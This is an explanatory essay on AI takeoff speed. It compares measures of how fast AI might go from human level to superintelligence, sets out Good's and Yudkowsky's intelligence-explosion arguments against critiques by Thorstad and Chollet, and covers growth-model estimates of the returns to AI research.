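# Fast and slow AI takeoff: returns on cognitive investment, hardware overhang and the single-first-system assumption

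## What takeoff speed means and how it is measured

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far above it. Takeoff speed is how quickly that happens. Researchers discuss scenarios that last anywhere from minutes to centuries. The range is wide partly because people disagree about how AI research works, and partly because they use "takeoff speed" for several different quantities.

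The British mathematician Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" (quoted in History of Information, *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*). He had described the same loop in Good (1962), where he supposed that engineers who could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard could, at many times the expense, build one with that of a baby, and for a little more, one with that of a baby Newton. They could then educate it, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger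 and far more economical machine.

The argument implies that machines would keep improving, but not how fast. Its premises are equally true whether a machine takes a week or ten years to design its successor, and they don't specify how much better each machine is than its designer.

### Basic terms

Developers train a modern AI model by using large amounts of data to adjust its internal numbers until it performs well. Running the finished model to answer a question or do a job is called inference. Both need compute, which can mean either the computing hardware or the number of computations it performs. The same chips can often do both kinds of work, so a company that has just finished a large training run also has the hardware to run many copies of the model.

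Software quality is how much AI capability or output a given amount of compute yields. *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, defines software broadly to include training algorithms, enhancements added after the main training run, synthetic data, ways of using extra compute at inference, and any other improvement that is not compute. The effects of hardware and software multiply, so AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model, uses "effective compute", which is software efficiency times training compute. If a developer triples both in a year, effective compute rises ninefold.

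AI research is fully automated when AI systems do all AI research and development without human labour. OpenAI had not reached this point in August 2026. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. People still set the research priorities and judged which results to pursue. More than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

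Superintelligence is an AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has a similar definition, which Fitch quotes in an interview with him in *Letter from Utopia*. The AI Futures Project tries to be more exact by requiring the gap between a superintelligence and the best humans to be twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. However, there is no agreed scale of ability for comparing the sizes of these gaps.

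### Four ways of measuring speed

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* measured takeoff speed by the time between human-level machine intelligence and superintelligence. In its categories, which the research project AI Impacts lists, a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. These categories matter for policy because, as the chapter summary *Superintelligence 6* points out, the length of the transition affects which responses are feasible. Usage has since changed. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Ajeya Cotra describes a "slow" view on which the world goes from automated science to something unrecognisable within years, which would be a moderate takeoff in Bostrom's categories.

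Forecasters who build explicit models prefer to measure takeoff speed by the calendar time between named milestones. The AI Futures Project's milestones include an "automated coder" that can replace a project's whole coding staff, a "superhuman AI researcher" that makes all the project's human researchers obsolete, and superintelligence. An earlier forecast, AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, started from a "superhuman coder" that can do the best human coder's job faster and is cheap enough to run in many copies. In a summary for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, the researcher Tom Davidson starts from a lower level of capability and asks how long AI takes to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. Davidson thinks this period, when AI is still sub-human but already has a huge impact, matters more than the period after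 AI reaches human level.

Davidson's milestones have two conditions. In the longer *Takeoff speeds report*, AI can "readily" perform a task only if the necessary workflow changes would be profitable and organisations could make them within a year. Automating a task also requires enough compute to replace everyone who does it, so an AI that can perform half of all cognitive tasks automates very little if the world's chips can run only one copy.

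Any milestone measure also depends on how the starting milestone is defined. Cotra suspects that people who expect human-level AI within a year or two often have a less demanding definition of it in mind. If so, they start measuring earlier, and the takeoff they describe looks longer than it would under a stricter one.

Takeoff speed can also be measured by economic growth. In his essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. An eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year doubling. Christiano expected a slow takeoff because he thought somebody would build a slightly worse version of a powerful AI before anybody built the powerful one.

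Davidson turns this test into a ratio of successive doubling times. If output doubles in eight years and then again in two, the ratio is four. Ratios of four or more count as fast, and ratios of two or less as slow. Davidson estimates from historical data that the doubling of world output that ended in 2019 took 19 years, and that all five doublings since 1913 had ratios below two. AI Impacts looked for past failures of the test, when world output doubled over some period without first having doubled over a period four times as long, and found them only before 3000 BC. Most fall around the beginnings of agriculture, where estimates of output are necessarily rough.

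The last measure converts speed into years of progress at the old pace. Cotra applies it to physical technology, such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. She asks how many years of progress, at the rate human scientists used to manage, would fit into one calendar year if AI took over all the intellectual work in those fields.

AI companies apply versions of this measure to AI itself in their safety policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold at double the rate of progress, meaning as much progress in one year as two years would bring at baseline. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective compute, a year at double the rate brings an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic also requires that the automation of research plausibly account for much of the doubling. OpenAI's highest threshold for self-improvement involves a larger speedup. *OpenAI’s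 red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* quotes one way to cross it, which is to produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and to keep that up for several months. The critique objects that OpenAI never defines a generation, so nobody can tell when progress has reached five times the 2024 pace.

Doubling the work that goes into research need not double the rate of progress. When Anthropic revised its policy in April 2026, it explained that readers could have taken the earlier wording to mean a doubling of researchers' productivity, which it did not intend. OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday likewise do not show that its research is moving four times as fast.

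### One trajectory, several verdicts

A hypothetical case shows how much the measures of takeoff speed can differ. Suppose that in year 0 a laboratory fully automates its AI research, using systems of roughly human level. AI progress then runs at twice its previous pace, and superintelligence arrives in year 20. For the first fifteen years, strict rules keep AI out of most of the economy. Governments then relax the rules, and AI output grows fivefold every year. Human output stays at $100 trillion a year throughout, and AI output adds to it.

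| Year | Human output ($ trillion) | AI output ($ trillion) | World output ($ trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 100 | 0.08 | 100.08 |
| 16 | 100 | 0.4 | 100.4 |
| 17 | 100 | 2 | 102 |
| 18 | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| 19 | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| 20 | 100 | 250 | 350 |

This takeoff is slow by Bostrom's bands because it lasts two decades. It is fast by Christiano's test because world output more than doubles between year 19 and year 20, after growing by only half in the four years before that. Adding ordinary growth of 3% a year to the human column would not change this result. By Anthropic's measure, the laboratory has made forty years of AI progress in twenty, which is enough to cross the company's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

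Whether a takeoff counts as fast or slow on this test depends mainly on how quickly AI output grows. The post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* argued that AI could advance gradually and still barely register in GDP until shortly before it transforms the economy. In a reply, Christiano worked out where the line between fast and slow falls if AI is a perfect substitute for human labour. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling of the economy comes as AI goes from 100% to 300% of human output, because total output then rises from two to four times human output. Over the preceding four years, AI grows from about 1% to 100% of human output, which almost doubles the total, and ordinary growth in human output completes the doubling. So growth much above threefold a year gives a fast takeoff, and growth below threefold gives a slow one. Christiano added that humans and AI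 are partly complements, each making the other's work more valuable, which would bring the gains forward and make the takeoff more gradual.

### Distinctions that the word "speed" hides

A takeoff can be both continuous and fast. A process is continuous if it has no large jumps, and fast if it covers a lot of ground in little time. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimetre away, but the slope is still steep. Progress could also be discontinuous but slow overall, with one sudden jump in ability before decades of stagnation. Christiano's test partly measures continuity as well as speed, because it checks whether an intermediate stage of growth comes before the explosive one.

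Forethought breaks the curve down further into five questions: how abruptly AI takes over the work of improving AI, how much faster progress is just after the handover than just before it, whether progress then keeps accelerating, how fast it gets at its peak, and how far it goes before physical limits stop it. These can vary independently. For example, an abrupt handover might speed up progress tenfold without any further acceleration, and a handover spread over ten years might still lead to runaway acceleration.

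Capability takeoff and impact takeoff can also happen at different speeds. Davidson uses the first term for the rise in what AI systems can do and the second for the rise in their effects on the world, whether in the economy, military power or technology. A laboratory might go from human-level AI to superintelligence in six months while regulation and safety concerns hold back its use for thirty years, in which case capability takeoff would be fast and impact takeoff slow. The invented trajectory above shows the reverse, with slow capability takeoff and fast impact takeoff. Davidson considers impact takeoff more important and harder to forecast.

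GDP is easy to observe and tends to move with military and technological power. Its main weakness as a measure of takeoff is that buildings and machines limit it in ways that they do not limit thought. In Davidson's growth model, if physical capital and technology stay fixed, even unlimited cognitive labour raises GDP only about fourfold. Economic signs may also appear long after dangerous capabilities do. Davidson concedes, however, that there is no direct way to measure the collective ability of all AI systems, so tracking it requires benchmarks and estimates.

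When takeoff starts is a separate question from how long it lasts. Researchers use "timelines" to refer to when milestones such as full automation will arrive. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, covers only timelines and not how long it would then take to reach superintelligence. Someone can consistently expect automated research next year and superintelligence forty years later.

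Takeoff speed and the date takeoff begins influence each other. Davidson notes that if the training requirements for human-level AI stay fixed, a faster takeoff means a later start, because the weaker systems that come first do less to speed up research. Cotra says that people who expect a slow takeoff probably also expect to wait longer for it to begin. These claims are compatible because Davidson holds the difficulty of reaching human-level AI constant, while Cotra compares people who disagree about it. Someone who thinks AI research is hard to speed up will tend to expect delay at every stage.

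### What determines the speed, and what follows from it

Much of the dispute over fast and slow takeoff is about the returns on cognitive investment, meaning how much further capability results when intelligence is used to improve intelligence. Bostrom expressed the rate of improvement as the effort applied to making a system smarter divided by how hard the system is to improve. Good's feedback loop increases the effort, since better AI does more and better research, but the remaining improvements may get harder to find at the same time. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* starts from Good's paragraph and treats the growth rate of this cognitive reinvestment as the problem to solve.

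Takeoff speed also depends on how much hardware exists when the first human-level system is built. If there are already enough chips to run millions of copies of it, capability could jump without new chip factories. That stock of chips is called a hardware overhang. If running even a handful of copies takes nearly all the available compute, growth has to wait for more chips or better software.

The number of systems that arrive together affects the consequences of takeoff speed more than the speed itself. A short takeoff leaves rivals little time to catch up, so a project that is a few months ahead might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. Some arguments about catastrophic risk assume that one system or project gets that far ahead, with nothing comparable to check it. Measuring takeoff speed cannot show whether those arguments need this single-first-system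 assumption or would hold equally well with several comparable systems.

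## Returns on cognitive investment: the argument and its critics

Good's feedback loop produces a fast takeoff only if each round of improvement makes possible another of about the same size or larger. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), treated this as a question of how large the returns on cognitive investment are. An AI can use its cognitive labour to get more hardware, get faster hardware or improve its algorithms, and each of these gives it more or better cognitive labour for the next round.

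Yudkowsky expected better algorithms to bring the largest returns, larger and faster minds somewhat smaller ones, and extra minds of the same quality the smallest. He expected faster minds to add more than extra ones because some discoveries have to come one after another, and larger minds to add more because no number of chimpanzees can match one human's intellectual output. He gave no measured rates for these returns. He thought it important that humans have never been able to make these investments in their own brains. Brains of roughly constant design produced everything from agriculture to computers, so the history of technology contains no example of such reinvestment.

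### The chain-reaction comparison

In a nuclear reactor, k is the average number of further neutrons each neutron produces. Yudkowsky used the same letter for the number of further improvements that each improvement to an AI makes possible. If k is 0.5, one improvement leads to half of another, then a quarter, and the total never exceeds two. If k is 0.9, the total approaches ten. If k is 1.5, the tenth round after the first improvement adds roughly 58 more, and the total grows without limit.

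The speed also depends on how long each round takes. When Enrico Fermi's team started the first human-made chain reaction in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. At that k, a doubling takes about 1,150 rounds. About 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late, which stretched the average round to about a tenth of a second, and the reaction could not sustain itself without them. If prompt neutrons alone had produced the same k, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

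So a very fast takeoff requires k well above 1 and short rounds. An AI that rewrites its own code or rents more servers can reinvest quickly, while one that needs a new chip factory has to wait years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls the length of a round the generation time and finds that growth cannot tend to infinity at a finite date unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero.

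Yudkowsky described three outcomes. In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1 because returns are logarithmic. For example, if a million units of work yield a gain of 6 (the base-10 logarithm of a million), adding those 6 units to the original million raises the gain by less than a hundred-thousandth. In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1 and AI gradually speeds up an economy that already grows exponentially. In an "intelligence explosion", k is far above 1 and rounds are short.

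He thought a self-improving AI would either stall without outside help or grow rapidly, with few systems staying near the border between the two. OpenAI's agents are not a clean test of this prediction, because people still direct the agents' work.

### Hominid brains

Yudkowsky's main evidence comes from human evolution. Natural selection has no foresight and never used a smarter brain to design the next one. If intelligence became sharply harder to improve as it rose, each step should have taken much longer than the last. But by his rough dates, evolution took 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and only 1.8 million to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*. He concludes that an AI that could use its gains in intelligence to make itself smarter still should improve faster and faster.

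Brain size provides a second argument. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, so if extra thinking had brought little benefit, a more efficient design would have allowed the brain to shrink. Hominid brains instead grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, which suggests that better design made additional brain tissue more valuable.

A critic can object that years are a poor measure of evolutionary effort. Selection for intelligence may have become far stronger once hominids began to compete mainly with their brains, so steady progress per year could hide falling returns to selection. Yudkowsky replies with a result from population genetics: a mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through a population of size N, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to spread. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has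 a 6% chance of spreading and takes about 875 generations, while one with a 0.3% advantage has a 0.6% chance and takes about 8,750. If the benefit of each mutation had shrunk tenfold in this way, brain evolution would have nearly stopped.

The formula concerns reproductive success, though, not intelligence itself. If hominids strongly preferred slightly cleverer mates, a tiny gain in intelligence could have greatly increased reproductive success. Yudkowsky accepts that such sexual selection would weaken his evidence.

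Another reading is that humans owe most of their lead over chimpanzees to language, which allowed knowledge to accumulate across people and generations. A species can cross that threshold only once, so AI might gain nothing comparable by getting smarter. Yudkowsky doubts that a species as young as ours is already most of the way past every such threshold. For example, AI systems might be able to copy a complete skill from one system to another, which humans cannot do between brains. His doubt is reasonable, but the fossil record cannot show how much a further threshold would be worth. The record also ends at the human level, and growth in brain size seems to have levelled off recently, since Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans. That might be because large-headed babies are difficult to give birth to, or because the returns on larger brains were falling.

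### Chess programs

The evidence from chess is more precise than the rough dates available for evolution. Running a fixed program on exponentially more hardware produces roughly linear gains in Elo, the rating system for chess players, while better software has produced much larger gains. Yudkowsky compares Deep Blue, which had a rating of about 2,700 and ran at 11.8 billion operations per second, with the later program Deep Rybka 3, which reached 3,202 at 2.4 billion. The newer program used a fifth of the computing power and was rated about 500 points higher, a lead that corresponds to an expected score of about 95%. The comparison exaggerates the gain from software, because the count of operations leaves out the special-purpose chess chips that did much of Deep Blue's searching. Still, it supports his view that an AI could make large gains on hardware it already had.

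The philosopher Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, emphasizes the hardware half of this record. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues that found the same pattern in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling: computing power rose exponentially while performance rose linearly at best. If intelligence behaves like these measures, exponential growth in intelligence would need even faster growth in computing power.

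However, whether progress looks linear depends on the scale. Under the Elo formula, each 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. Neither scale is obviously the right one for intelligence. The chess record also includes no programs that improved themselves, since human programmers found the better algorithms. The ratings alone do not measure how much more effort each improvement took.

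### Moore's law

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or eighteen months in some versions. Yudkowsky asks what would happen if the engineers ran on the chips. After the first eighteen-month doubling they would think twice as fast, so the next doubling would take nine months and the one after that four and a half, and their speed would reach infinity after 36 months.

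He used this calculation to argue that human engineers produced the trend, so it should change when faster engineers take over. Economists make a similar point with the Lucas critique, a warning that an observed regularity can break down once the behaviour behind it changes. Progress would stay on its old schedule only if chips became harder to improve at exactly the rate that the engineers got faster. He didn't believe the calculation as a forecast, because he expected algorithms to matter more than chips, and an AI to avoid waiting for chip factories if it could.

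Thorstad replies that the semiconductor industry sustained Moore's law by putting vastly more labour and capital into research. He cites Bloom and colleagues, who found that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Research productivity also fell in drug discovery, where a billion dollars, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first, so replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't change which problems are left.

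The eighteen-fold fall in research productivity is less damaging to Yudkowsky's thought experiment than it looks. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies transistor counts about three million times. If research effort had grown in step with the chips, it would have grown far more than the eighteen-fold increase needed to keep the doublings on schedule, so rising difficulty would not have stopped the loop. Thorstad's stronger objections here are that better chips also need mines, factories and energy, which thought alone cannot supply, and that intelligence does not increase in proportion to the number of transistors.

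### Effort against difficulty

Bostrom put the contest between effort and difficulty into a formula, which Thorstad examines in detail:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort applied to a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. If a project applies 100 units of effort a year and recalcitrance is 10, the system gains 10 units of intelligence a year. If effort then doubles to 200, the yearly gain rises to about 13 if recalcitrance rises to 15, but falls to about 7 if recalcitrance rises to 30.

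When the AI does the design work, effort depends on the AI's own ability. The table assumes that effort is at first just enough to double ability in 12 months, and that it then doubles each time ability doubles, staying constant in between.

| Change in recalcitrance at each doubling of ability | 1st doubling (months) | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves | 12 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | Heads for infinity at 24 months |
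| Stays the same | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | Exponential |
| Rises by half | 12 | 18 | 27 | 40.5 | More units a month, but slower doublings |
| Doubles | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 | Linear |
| Triples | 12 | 36 | 108 | 324 | Fewer units a month |

In Bostrom's most explosive case, shown in the first row, recalcitrance falls as fast as ability rises. In his version, intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. He justified the falling recalcitrance by arguing that AI capacity had doubled about every eighteen months under roughly constant effort, thanks to Moore's law and better software. Each doubling adds twice as many units of capacity as the one before, so under constant effort the effort per unit would halve each time.

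Thorstad rejects both parts of this reading of history, since effort rose a great deal and intelligence did not keep pace with hardware. The second objection matters much more, because the eighteen-fold increase was in the effort needed for each doubling of transistors. Later doublings added far more transistors than early ones, so the effort per added transistor still fell steeply. If intelligence were proportional to the number of transistors, Bostrom would be nearly right about recalcitrance. But transistor counts rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, so computers would also have become 33 million times more intelligent, which Thorstad finds implausible. If each doubling instead adds an equal step of intelligence, as the chess ratings might suggest, recalcitrance rose eighteen-fold.

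Bostrom also listed ways in which recalcitrance might drop suddenly. Engineers could simplify the first computer emulation of a human brain, an AI could absorb the contents of a large library, or a single missing insight could be all that was needed. Thorstad grants that the first two are plausible but sees no reason to expect their gains to continue long enough to produce superintelligence. He thinks the third restates the hope of an intelligence explosion without giving evidence for it.

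### Intelligence and the ability to design it

A self-improving AI needs to be good at designing AI, which may not be the same as being intelligent. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) connected the two with his proportionality thesis, the premise that a gain in intelligence always brings a gain of the same proportion in skill at designing intelligent systems. If a system 10% more intelligent than its designer can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, 25 generations multiply intelligence almost elevenfold.

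The result depends heavily on the word "always". Suppose the first gain is 10% and each later gain is four-fifths of the one before (8%, then 6.4%, and so on). The system then never gets more than about 63% above its starting point.

Chalmers supported the premise by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He argued that a fairly small difference in ability separated Turing, who designed a computer, from someone who would have designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. It cannot show that returns stay high over many rounds of improvement. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing and much worse at designing computers, so the example doesn't even show that intelligence and design ability rise together.

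Rapid growth can also stop after a long run. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 projected that it would become infinite by 2026. United Nations projections from 2019 instead showed it levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100. Thorstad uses this case to argue that anyone who predicts many orders of magnitude of accelerating growth needs strong evidence that the growth will last. This is a fair demand to make of Chalmers and Bostrom, but it has less force against a more modest forecast in which AI progress accelerates for a few years and then slows. Such a period could still take AI well past human ability.

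### Intelligence and its environment

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras software library, objected to an earlier step. In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, he argued that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing, a culture and a particular set of problems, so designers cannot raise it indefinitely just by improving the brain. He added that people with exceptionally high IQs do not gain exceptional power over the world. In his view, no individual human can build an AI alone. It takes a civilisation, with its books, tools and institutions, and civilisation has long been improving itself in this way without exploding.

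Yudkowsky answered Chollet point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He agreed that a mind needs some experience of its environment, but saw no reason why it should need so much that progress would be slow. He also argued that differences among humans are weak evidence about the possible range of intelligence, because all humans have nearly the same brain. Similarly, nobody could have inferred that humans would never build rockets from the fact that the smartest chimpanzee does not.

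His favourite example was AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself Go by playing against itself. In three days it surpassed what humans had learned about the game over centuries. This disproves any general claim that one system cannot outdo a civilisation's accumulated knowledge. But Go is a favourable case, because the rules are exact and a computer can play millions of games without interacting with the outside world. Work on AI algorithms has some of these advantages when tests are quick and cheap, but fewer when a test requires training a large model.

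Chollet's argument about bottlenecks is harder to dismiss. In the AI Podcast interview *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he accepts that self-improvement is real, but says that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. Yudkowsky answers in the MIRI reply that intelligent agents look for ways round bottlenecks and often find them, and that this is why the world economy has kept growing exponentially. He guesses that researchers whose brains ran a thousand times faster might speed up AI progress only fifty-fold, which would still be enormous. Economic growth counts against Chollet's claim that self-improving systems progress only linearly in practice, but it doesn't show that there will be an intelligence explosion. Thorstad points out that at 2% growth a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years.

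Chollet considers recent scientific progress roughly linear despite a great increase in resources, and MIRI's reply broadly accepts this. Chollet and Yudkowsky disagree about the cause. Chollet points to growing specialisation and the difficulty of coordinating many people, and expects similar problems to slow AI. Yudkowsky blames bureaucracy and the limits of human brains, which each generation has to educate from scratch, whereas an AI could copy what it knows. If he is right, AIs doing research could escape much of the slowdown, but they would face it too if ideas themselves are getting harder to find.

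### What the argument leaves to measurement

Yudkowsky treated the size of the returns as an open question and described his predictions as qualitative. He warned against picking one historical curve and assuming that AI would follow it. Chess ratings, transistor counts and brain evolution followed different curves because they had different inputs. He proposed that each side write down its assumed returns as explicit functions, so that past data could rule some of them out.

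Thorstad's evidence of diminishing returns doesn't settle the question alone either, because a loop can speed up even as ideas get harder to find, provided research effort grows fast enough. To test this, researchers need to measure how much a doubling of software quality adds to the effective research effort of an AI workforce, and how much more effort the next doubling requires. Measuring in doublings also avoids the need for an absolute scale of intelligence. Chess and Moore's law provide rough estimates of the second quantity for other technologies, but the informal debate provides neither for AI software.

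## The growth equation and estimates of the returns

Economists have a standard equation for technologies that get harder to improve as they advance. Charles Jones proposed it in 1995 to explain economic growth, and researchers who model AI takeoff often apply it to software. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, write it as:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

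Here A is software quality, dA/dt is how fast it rises, and E is the amount of research labour. The parameter λ (lambda) measures how strongly the pace of progress responds to more labour at one time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only 41% faster, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The parameter β (beta) measures how fast improvements get harder to find as software gets better. Dividing both sides by A makes its effect easier to see:

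growth rate of A = E^λ ÷ A^β

If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays fixed, the growth rate halves each time software quality doubles. For growth to stay steady, the number of researchers has to keep rising so that E^λ keeps up with A^β. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth, because research produces the growth but the extra researchers have to come from outside the equation.

For E^λ and A^β to rise together, λ times the growth rate of E must equal β times the growth rate of A. It follows that:

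λ/β = growth rate of software quality ÷ growth rate of research labour

The ratio of λ to β is the returns to research effort, or r. If r is 2, software quality doubles twice each time the total research done in a field doubles. For the economy as a whole, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a λ of 0.75 and a β of 2.4, which makes r about 0.31. At that value, research effort that grows by 4% a year sustains technological progress of only 1.25% a year.

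### What full automation changes

Once AI systems do all the research, the supply of researchers depends on the software itself. Suppose that software quality measures how efficiently AI systems run. If it doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E equals A times some constant k. Putting kA in place of E gives:

growth rate of A = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

Each improvement now has two effects. It enlarges the research workforce, which raises the growth rate through λ, and it uses up one of the easier ideas, which lowers the growth rate through β. If λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, each doubling of software quality takes less time than the one before. If r is below 1, progress continues, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same amount of time.

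In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this with AI systems that write research papers. At first, one system writes one paper a month, and two papers double its efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two systems. If the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18, they last three months and four and a half months. If the second instead takes three papers and the third takes four and a half, they last one and a half months and just over one month, and if the pattern continues, the calculated efficiency becomes infinite after eight months.

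As AI improves its own software, further improvements get harder to find. Eth and Davidson's central argument is that this slows the feedback loop only if each doubling of software performance takes more than twice as much work as the last. They think each doubling has probably taken less than that, so a software intelligence explosion could follow full automation of AI research even without more hardware.

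Some papers use r for a different quantity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* defines r as 1 + λ − β, the exponent on A in the formula for dA/dt after full automation. Both quantities have their threshold at 1, so they are easy to confuse, but they can differ elsewhere. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, for example, λ/β is 2 and the exponent is 1.5. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) writes φ for 1 − β and states the condition as φ + λ > 1, provided AI labour can make up for a shortage of compute. Below, r always means λ/β.

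### Tenfold acceleration in 17 months

Chan and colleagues work out how quickly progress could accelerate. They take their parameters from Ho and Whitfill, who estimated the returns in three fields of AI research for *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). The averages are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, which makes r about 1.39.

The difference between λ and β is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to halve the compute needed to train a model to a given level. The second doubling takes about 3.4 months, the third 2.6 and the fourth 2.0. The growth rate reaches ten times its starting value after about eight and a half doublings.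 Rounded up to nine, the doublings take about 17 months in total, and by then a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

If the same pattern continued, software quality would become infinite after 19 months. That is impossible, because hardware runs at a finite speed and some problems can't be solved until others are. Ord and Trammell have developed objections like these to using the equation at such speeds.

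The value of λ is a problem well before that point. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, and Ho and Whitfill concede that a value above 1 is unrealistic. Their data cannot separate λ from β well. If progress slows while the workforce is growing, the cause could be crowding among researchers (a low λ) or ideas getting harder to find (a high β). They hope that the ratio of the two, r, is more reliable than either parameter alone. The ratio is enough to determine whether progress accelerates, but the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β. The table varies only λ and β, keeping r at 1.39 and the first doubling at 4.5 months.

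| λ | β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Months until progress is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 76% | 17 |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 82% | 23 |
| 0.70 | 0.51 | 87% | 32 |

With a more plausible λ, the tenfold acceleration takes roughly two to three years. But the example starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any immediate speed-up when a large AI workforce takes over from human researchers. Forethought guesses that this speed-up could cut the doubling time to a month or two.

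A value of r below 1 rules out runaway acceleration, but software can still improve very fast for a year if the starting pace is high enough. In one of Forethought's examples, the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, so each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. Software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. Forethought compares this, very roughly, with a year of recent progress from software, hardware and spending combined. If r is 3 and the first doubling also takes a month, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

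### Estimating r from human research

The equation treats human and AI labour alike, so researchers can estimate r before AI does all the work. They divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. For example, if efficiency triples every year while the number of researchers doubles, r is log 3 ÷ log 2, or about 1.6.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho made the first systematic estimates for software in 2024. Their best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers test each proposed change and record how much it improves the program's rating. The researchers converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and used the number of tests to measure research effort. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* reports an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. This estimate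 is slightly below the threshold, but the uncertainty is large enough that the true value could be above it.

Epoch AI also studied computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software. The median estimates for these four fields were all above 1, but none was significantly above 1. For each field, Epoch AI had only one average rate of software progress, which it combined with a count of the people publishing in the field. The data for chess were much better, so Epoch AI gave the chess result more weight.

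Forethought relied mainly on the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision, because that field is closer to modern AI than the chess program or the mathematical software. It also made a rough estimate for algorithms in general. The typical algorithm for large problems became 28% more efficient each year over several decades, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 4, though Forethought warns that the assumptions are questionable. After allowing for improvements that these figures miss, its best guess for r was between 1 and 4.

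The form of the equation is an assumption. Forethought defends it with the examples of solar panels and transistors, whose costs have fallen by a fairly steady proportion with each doubling of cumulative production. But producing more of something is not the same as doing more research on it, and Forethought accepts that a different relationship could overturn its analysis.

Ho and Whitfill added language models to the comparison and measured research effort by the number of published papers. Their central estimates for language models, computer vision and reinforcement learning run from about 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% interval for reinforcement learning is wide, from 0.38 to 2.71. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1, and its lower end is barely above 1.

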